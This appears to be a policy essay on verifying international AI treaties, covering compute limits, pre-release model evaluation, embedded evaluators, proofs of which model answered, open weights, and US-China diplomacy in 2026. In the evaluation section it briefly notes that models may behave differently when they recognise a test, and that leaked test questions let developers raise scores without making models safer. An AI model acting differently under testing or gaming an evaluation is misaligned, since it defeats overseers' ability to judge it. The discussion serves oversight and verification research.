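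The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, makes the more basic objection that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, energy and talent. As a point about verification this seems too strong, since the IAEA has long accounted for nuclear material in civil industry without capping how much a country may have. The point about competition is harder to answer. Daley accepts that a country expecting a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Countries further behind would welcome the warning, so a compute treaty might attract many members quite easily but still lack the one or two whose data centres mattered most.

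## Verifying claims about AI models as parties are added

An inspectorate could account for every AI chip in the world and still not know whether the models trained on those chips could help somebody make a biological weapon. Inspectors can identify chips by serial number and see when one is missing, but the theft of a model is harder to detect because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

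Inspectors also can't count a model's abilities, so they have to set it tasks, and a failure may only mean that they didn't ask often enough or in the right way. If a model completes a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts, testers who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. Telling language models to think step by step made them much better at many tasks (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*), so testers who didn't know this would have underrated them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

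Even a good test's results go out of date, because developers can keep training a model after its release. A company that updated its model every week would produce 52 versions a year, and a treaty would have to specify how big a change requires a new test.

### Four claims a treaty might check

A treaty might ask a state to support four claims about a model:

- independent testers evaluated it before release;
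- the model in use is the one they evaluated;
- its weights are secure against theft;
- nobody used a banned kind of training on it.

The security of model weights is hard to verify. An inspector can examine locks, passwords and access records, but she can't establish that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Her notes on weak points would help a thief, so the risk grows with each government that receives them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on general standards for protecting weights while keeping their own measures secret, as countries already do with encryption equipment. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such a promise is easier to agree on than a security standard,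 but inspectors have no way to measure compliance with it.

The claim about banned training is that none took place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. Checks on compute could reveal a run that was too large, but a forbidden method used in a small run would look much like ordinary work on the same chips. To detect it, inspectors would need the job records or a staff member willing to talk.

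Evaluation before release is the most practical claim to begin with, because outsiders already do some of it.

### What outside evaluators have been given

In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tested the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the American company Anthropic released it. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. A wider network of national institutes has also run a joint testing trial, using software that two members developed. The governments involved were friendly and had fairly little to hide from one another.

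In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shares some information with evaluators but withholds it from the public because it could help malicious actors or has commercial value.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other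 evaluators face tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

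The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, although the two already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter.

A separate METR review, which began before the September pledge, gives a better idea of what reviewers can learn from internal access that they couldn't learn from public reports. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also compared the public and private versions of a company risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic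 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the details might have shown other developers how to go faster. That defence is reasonable, and a state could offer it under a treaty. Britain might still accept METR's word, but China has much less reason to accept a Californian nonprofit's conclusion when an American company has removed most of the best evidence.

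### Tests between two states

The United States and China have talked about testing but do not inspect each other's models. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The table shows how evaluation before release might work at three sizes of treaty.

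| | Two states | Ten states with a shared evaluator | Global body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | Each state, under agreed rules | A small team at the evaluator | Members write ordinary tests; a small closed team writes the dangerous ones |
| Who runs them | Each state, on the other's models | The evaluator's staff, at the developer's offices | National institutes, with the closed team for dangerous tests |
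| Who sees the results | The two governments | The evaluator sees everything; members see conclusions and brief reasons | Members see a short conclusion |
| What may leak | Questions to the developer; the model's abilities and weaknesses to a rival | Questions and company secrets through staff | Questions through repeated use; the identity of dangerous models to every member |

Having each state test its own models and send the other a report would be simpler, and nothing secret would have to cross the border, but a government that wanted its model to pass could test it without much effort. Its report might still be accurate about every test it described. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns that AI developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside oversight, and the same applies to reports from a government with a stake in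 the result.

A rival would try much harder to find a model's dangerous abilities, which makes its results more convincing but also more useful to the rival. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification, which mostly confirms something the inspected side has already claimed, from evaluation, which may uncover something new. An American officer who counted warheads on a Russian missile was checking a number Russia had given him, whereas an American who tested a Chinese model might discover a way around its safeguards or a hacking ability its developers had missed.

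*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Each company could already use the other's public models as a customer, so testing them would have revealed less than testing unreleased ones.

The tests are secret too, because a thorough test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains hard questions about making one, and probably the correct answers. Bucknall and colleagues add that anybody trying to build a dangerous model could use a numerical score to measure their progress. If American testers ran such a test on Chinese computers, the operators could record the questions, but running it on American computers would require China to hand over the weights. A sealed computer that hid the questions from one side and the weights from the other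 would solve this, much as an information barrier does for warheads. Early trials suggest that such a system can protect test questions, but two hostile governments would demand far more of it than the researchers did.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore think rivals would find it easier to cooperate on shared protocols and on research into verification than on the evaluations themselves. A protocol could list the abilities to test for, the number of attempts and the format of the report, while each side kept its test questions private. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

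The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wants the two countries to share approaches to testing AI models for more sensitive abilities, including the discovery of new pathogens. That seems possible if "approaches" means general methods. Sharing the test questions would be much riskier, although two countries with large biological research programmes would learn less from each other's questions than most other countries would.

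### Ten states and a shared evaluator

AI experts are scarce enough to be worth pooling. With ten states, the case for pooling is even stronger for the few experts who also understand biological weapons. IFP, a technology policy think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build their technical capacity for verification.

As with warhead designs, the danger of sharing a test of an AI model's biological capabilities depends on who receives it. A state without its own experts could learn from the questions which steps in making a weapon are hardest. The evaluator would therefore have to keep the questions from most of the governments that paid for them, and those governments would have to trust the evaluator's staff as IAEA members trust the agency's inspectors.

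The terms at Anthropic suggest two ways to make this easier. Different teams could have access to different information, so that biologists could write and run the biological test without seeing the company's training methods. And if a state insisted on removing part of a report, the evaluator could say publicly that the missing part mattered, without disclosing it. Ten governments would then at least know how far they could rely on the conclusion.

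A treaty could also avoid some of the problems with the present arrangements by requiring members to fund the evaluator and letting the evaluator assign its own staff. Developers would then neither choose nor pay the people who test their models, but they would still control the buildings, the computers and their employees' answers.

### A global body

More members would improve some tests, because speakers of many languages can catch failures that English-speaking testers miss. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests for false or biased content need not involve national security secrets. A global body could publish such tests, let national institutes run them and compare the results.

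In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article posted by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that safety assessments should rest on tests that third parties run and others can repeat. That is good scientific practice, but a state can't repeat a test without having a copy of it. Two governments might accept sharing tests on some subjects, but if 190 governments had the questions from a biological weapons test, somebody would probably leak them or use them.

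Secret test questions also stop being useful once developers can record them. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 questions and uses 100 new ones on each model, on computers where the developer can record them. Testing ten models a year would use up half the collection in a year. Testing sixty would use it all up in four months, after which developers could train their models on the questions and get good scores without making the models any safer. How quickly the questions run out depends on the number of models tested rather than the number of parties, but a larger treaty is likely to cover more models.

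The results also need protection. If a global body told every member that a certain model had failed the biological test, malicious members would learn which weights to steal. The body could instead release only a short conclusion, such as that the developer had met the testing rules. Most members would then know less about the model than either party to a two-state treaty would, but more than they do now.

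### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches that could complement one another. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access, proof-based verification on mathematical proof, and infrastructure-based verification on the hardware that models run on. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

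Oversight is the most developed. Embedded evaluators and national institutes already do it, but only with the consent of companies in friendly countries. Infrastructure is much less developed. Chips and network devices might one day report what a data centre ran, but rival states could not yet rely on such reports.

Proof-based methods have advanced quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer prove which model produced a reply. The developer first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. It then sends a proof with its reply, and anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. An evaluator could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and other parties could later check that the public was using the same model.

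Checking a proof that a reply came from the declared model took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Producing the proof took 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. If a developer had to prove only one in every thousand replies, chosen at random after it had sent them, its computing would rise by about 7 to 9%. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of its replies, 300 such checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

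The prototype has serious limits. It handles only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, far fewer than in many real conversations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It also works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of the 192 ordinary replies researchers tested fully matched the words this version ranked highest. A developer would have to give the public the whole-number version, or genuine replies would fail the strictest check.

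A valid proof shows that a declaration about one reply is correct, but not that the declarations are complete, because a developer could run an untested model for its own staff or for an army and never submit those replies. Finding that model would take oversight or monitoring of the hardware.

Oversight depends most on the number of parties, since each new member may want to send people or read their findings. A proof works the same way for two governments or fifty. All fifty would have to trust the software, but FlashProve's code is public, so they could examine it themselves. Bucknall and colleagues favour developing verification tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, because a rival that helped to build a tool might hide a weakness in it. Infrastructure depends on the number of parties less than oversight does, but more than proofs do. Many governments can share the same reports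 from chips, but each has to accept hardware that is much harder to examine than code.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the developer controls its model, but some developers publish the weights. FlashProve used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which people can download from the website Hugging Face under Meta's licence. Anyone who downloads it can run the model on private computers, train it further and remove its safeguards.

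A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a published model is available in every state. Suppose ten states require evaluation before release and a developer in an eleventh publishes an untested model. People in the ten can download it the same day. Their governments could ban its use, but enforcing the ban would mean monitoring every computer able to run it. If a later test reveals a dangerous ability, nobody can recall the weights.

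The rule therefore has to apply before publication, in every state with a developer able to train such a model and willing to publish it. There may be few such states now. Including states that only use models helps little, because they have nothing to evaluate before release. As training gets cheaper, more states will have such developers, and one state that stays outside the treaty could undo the work of all the others.

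Open weights make a model easier to test. Any government can download the weights and run secret test questions on its own computers, without asking the developer's permission or revealing the questions. Everyone can also confirm that they have the same file. The evaluation can be as good with 190 parties as with two, but it happens after the weights are released, so it can't prevent the release.

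Keeping weights private slows the spread of abilities but does not stop it. Developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers (a method called distillation), learn from published research, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. By that estimate, if the United States and its allies tested every model thoroughly but China stayed outside their treaty, a Chinese developer could publish an untested model of similar ability about half a year later.

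## Whether to begin with two states or with many

Bringing China into a treaty would stop a Chinese developer from catching up with the Americans half a year later, but developers in other countries could still do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States and China stopped advancing AI, the next closest developer would catch up in about two years. Other states would therefore have to join at some point. Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether they should join from the start, and on what terms.

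### Three proposals

The simplest proposal is for the United States and China to make a deal first and leave other countries until later. Their deal might include a rule like Daley's on declaring large training runs. Supporters of starting with these two countries point out that they develop most of the leading models. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials add that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could take that benefit to the United States as a reason to say very little.

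The best-known proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use. They expected companies to adopt some of these rules voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow, so they say more about the eventual arrangement than about which parties should begin it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation closer to an agency with many members from the start.

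Scher and colleagues combine the two ideas in their draft agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which could later admit other states with great power or special leverage over AI, possibly including the Netherlands. The drafters want to keep the council small because rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree. The wider coalition would include as many countries as possible. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the United States and China would also verify compliance by their own means.

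Countries that joined later would accept limits on training without having the same say over them as the first members. In return, they would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

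The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, about 320 chips would reach the ban threshold in 90 days, and about three would reach the monitoring threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover even some smaller training runs. Almost any state could break limits this low, which is why the drafters insist that a halt must eventually extend to every country.

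### The argument for starting with two

The argument for a US-China deal first has three premises:

1. Only a few states can train the most capable models.
2. Two parties can agree on deeper checks than many can.
3. Other states can join the system once it works.

Very few countries have enough chips for the largest training runs, but a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's needs only about 1,300 H100s for 90 days. The case for starting with two states is therefore much stronger for a deal about the most advanced models than for a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

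The second has some support from New START, under which officers looked inside each other's missiles. Yet in 1972 Washington and Moscow had only each other to persuade, and they still had no inspections until 1988. With only two parties, fewer governments must consent, but if those two are rivals, the refusals that are hardest to overcome may remain.

Political scientists have debated a more general version of this premise, that agreements with more members have to be less demanding. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group can reduce this trade-off by admitting members in the right order. The states that most want to cooperate first set demanding rules, then admit others as they become willing to accept those rules. The final agreement can be more demanding than if all the states had negotiated it together.

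A treaty that begins with two states can end up with more inspections than one that begins with many, if changing the number requires a large majority. Suppose five states ideally want 20, 18, 10, 6 and 4 inspections a year, and any change needs four of their five votes. If all five start together with no inspections and raise the number one at a time, they stop at 6, because only three of them want more. Suppose instead that the two states that want the most inspections begin alone and settle on 18. The other three join later because they would rather accept 18 inspections than stay outside the treaty. Reducing the number would also take four votes, and only three states want to reduce it, so it stays at 18.

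However, the result depends on who goes first. If the states that wanted 6 and 4 had begun, they would have settled on 4, and the number would have risen only to 6 after the others joined. This is a serious problem for using the theory to support a US-China deal. Those two countries matter most because of their models and chips, but they aren't necessarily the keenest on inspection. The theory might instead favour starting with Britain and other countries whose institutes already share test results, but most of the chips would then be outside the agreement.

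Gilligan (2004) challenged the trade-off in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* He argued that it arises when an agreement makes every member adopt the same policy. If members can take on different commitments, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' commitments. In the example, each state could accept the number of inspections it wanted, for a total of 58, compared with 30 if all five accepted 6.

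Letting each state choose its own commitments works well when each contribution is useful on its own, as with pollution cuts. It works less well against secret training runs, because a developer could choose a country that accepted only four inspections. A treaty could avoid this by basing duties on what a state has rather than what it is willing to accept. The OPCW already does something similar by basing the number of inspections on the number of declared plants. A rule based on chips would put most of the burden on the United States and China, and very little on a country with almost no chips until it bought more.

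### Can rules for two be widened?

The premise that other states can join later has the least historical support. START I grew from two parties to five under the same inspection rules, but the new parties had inherited their bases and officers from the Soviet Union, one of the original two. In 2007 the United States and Russia urged other countries to give up the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, but none took up the idea. China later declined to join US-Russian nuclear arms talks, pointing to its much smaller arsenal.

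Adding states to an existing agreement has worked better where joining required little of them or brought a large reward. Only three states negotiated the 1963 test ban and more than 100 soon signed it, but it required no inspections. New members of the European Union have adopted a huge body of existing law because they wanted access to its market.

The closest precedent for a compute treaty is probably the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the other negotiators, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not agreed on it. States without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, but France and China did so only in 1992. The two powers' text became almost universal only after other states helped rewrite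 it, and reaching that membership took far longer than the two years that Scher and colleagues allow before a third country catches up.

Some parts of a US-China agreement would be easy to extend to more countries, such as the method for counting computation or a monitoring device that both sides had tested. A list of named data centres would not help a third country, and a fixed quota of visits between two parties would need replacing. A rule that both parties must consent to any change would be worse, because with twelve members it would give a veto either to every member or only to the founders. The founders could avoid renegotiating later by writing the terms of entry at the beginning. Scher and colleagues try to do this in their draft, which is its main advantage.

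### The argument for starting with many

Supporters of creating an agency from the start argue that the ability to train dangerous models will spread, that states left out of writing the rules won't accept them, and that an inspectorate takes years to build. If they are right, it would be too late to start building the agency once those other states matter.

The point about time is the strongest. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and opened for signature in January 1993, but the OPCW did not begin work until 1997. Suppose a third country catches up two years into a US-China deal, and an AI inspectorate takes four years to set up. Starting work on the inspectorate when the deal begins, rather than when the third country catches up, would cut the time that country goes without inspection from four years to two. The parties could also start building before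 the politics are settled. The CTBTO has spent three decades running and extending a monitoring network for a treaty that is still not in force.

The claim about outsiders is too strong. Most states accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though two powers had drafted it and it imposed unequal duties. But they demanded something in return, and the countries that make chips are well placed to do the same. El Balad reports that China and the Netherlands have jointly backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. The Dutch foreign minister also insisted that export controls were his country's decision, and he opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chip-making equipment to China. A US-China agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch government evidently expects to be asked for it.

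The main weakness of starting with many states is that an agency without the two leading AI powers would have very little to inspect. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.) Even the IAEA began with a small group. Eight countries worked on its statute at first, and the Soviet Union and three others joined them before a conference of 81 states approved it in 1956.

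### US-China diplomacy in 2026

For now, governments are starting with two states, though they have made little progress. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety. In September, when Xi visited Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

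Neither announcement mentions verification. In a speech in November, Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Either state could also keep quiet about an incident, leaving the other to find out for itself. The comparison with the nuclear hotline is not very encouraging, because Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in 1963 but only began admitting each other's missile inspectors 25 years later.

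Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the meeting includes this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outside observer of a missile launch can't see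 whether an officer made the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. No public account of that session seems to have appeared by early December. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

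Military contacts have grown too, but slowly. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes November meetings on crisis communication and avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. The two militaries have not yet finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree. An agreement to admit inspectors to data centres would be much harder to finish.

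The United States has asked for some checks on its own companies. On 3 December, officials met six signatories of a voluntary domestic accord, who agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. The accord gives China no access, although Washington could one day offer to exchange auditors' reports.

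Chinese experts seem more open to rules on safety than to limits on training. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish account of the forum, says the speakers rejected American executives' calls to slow down. These experts don't speak for the government, but if Beijing agrees with them, a first agreement is more likely to cover incident reports than a limit on computation.

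By early December, then, neither government had publicly accepted any verification of its AI work, whether by the other or by an international body.

### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of a US-China deal should reconsider if a developer in a third country trains a model close to the best American and Chinese ones within the next year or so, because that would undermine their first premise. They should also worry if another two years of dialogue produce nothing that one side can check about the other. A modest test would be whether the two governments can agree on a form for reporting incidents, so that each could compare the other's reports with what its own intelligence agencies had seen. If they can't, the claim that two governments can agree on deeper checks is much less convincing.

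Supporters of creating an agency from the start would have to change their view if the United States and China signed an agreement with real inspections and other countries then joined it without renegotiating it. South Korea and the Netherlands would be the most informative cases, since both have leverage and could hold out for better terms. The case for bringing in many members immediately would also weaken if the two leading countries pulled further ahead of everyone else, or if talks about an agency went on for several years with neither of them willing to join.

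The draft by Scher and colleagues also depends on a prediction that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states, with sanctions for those that need more persuasion. The hard case would be a friendly country that refused, such as an American ally with its own AI industry. If Washington would not put pressure on that ally, or Beijing on one of its partners, both founders would knowingly leave that country outside the coalition.
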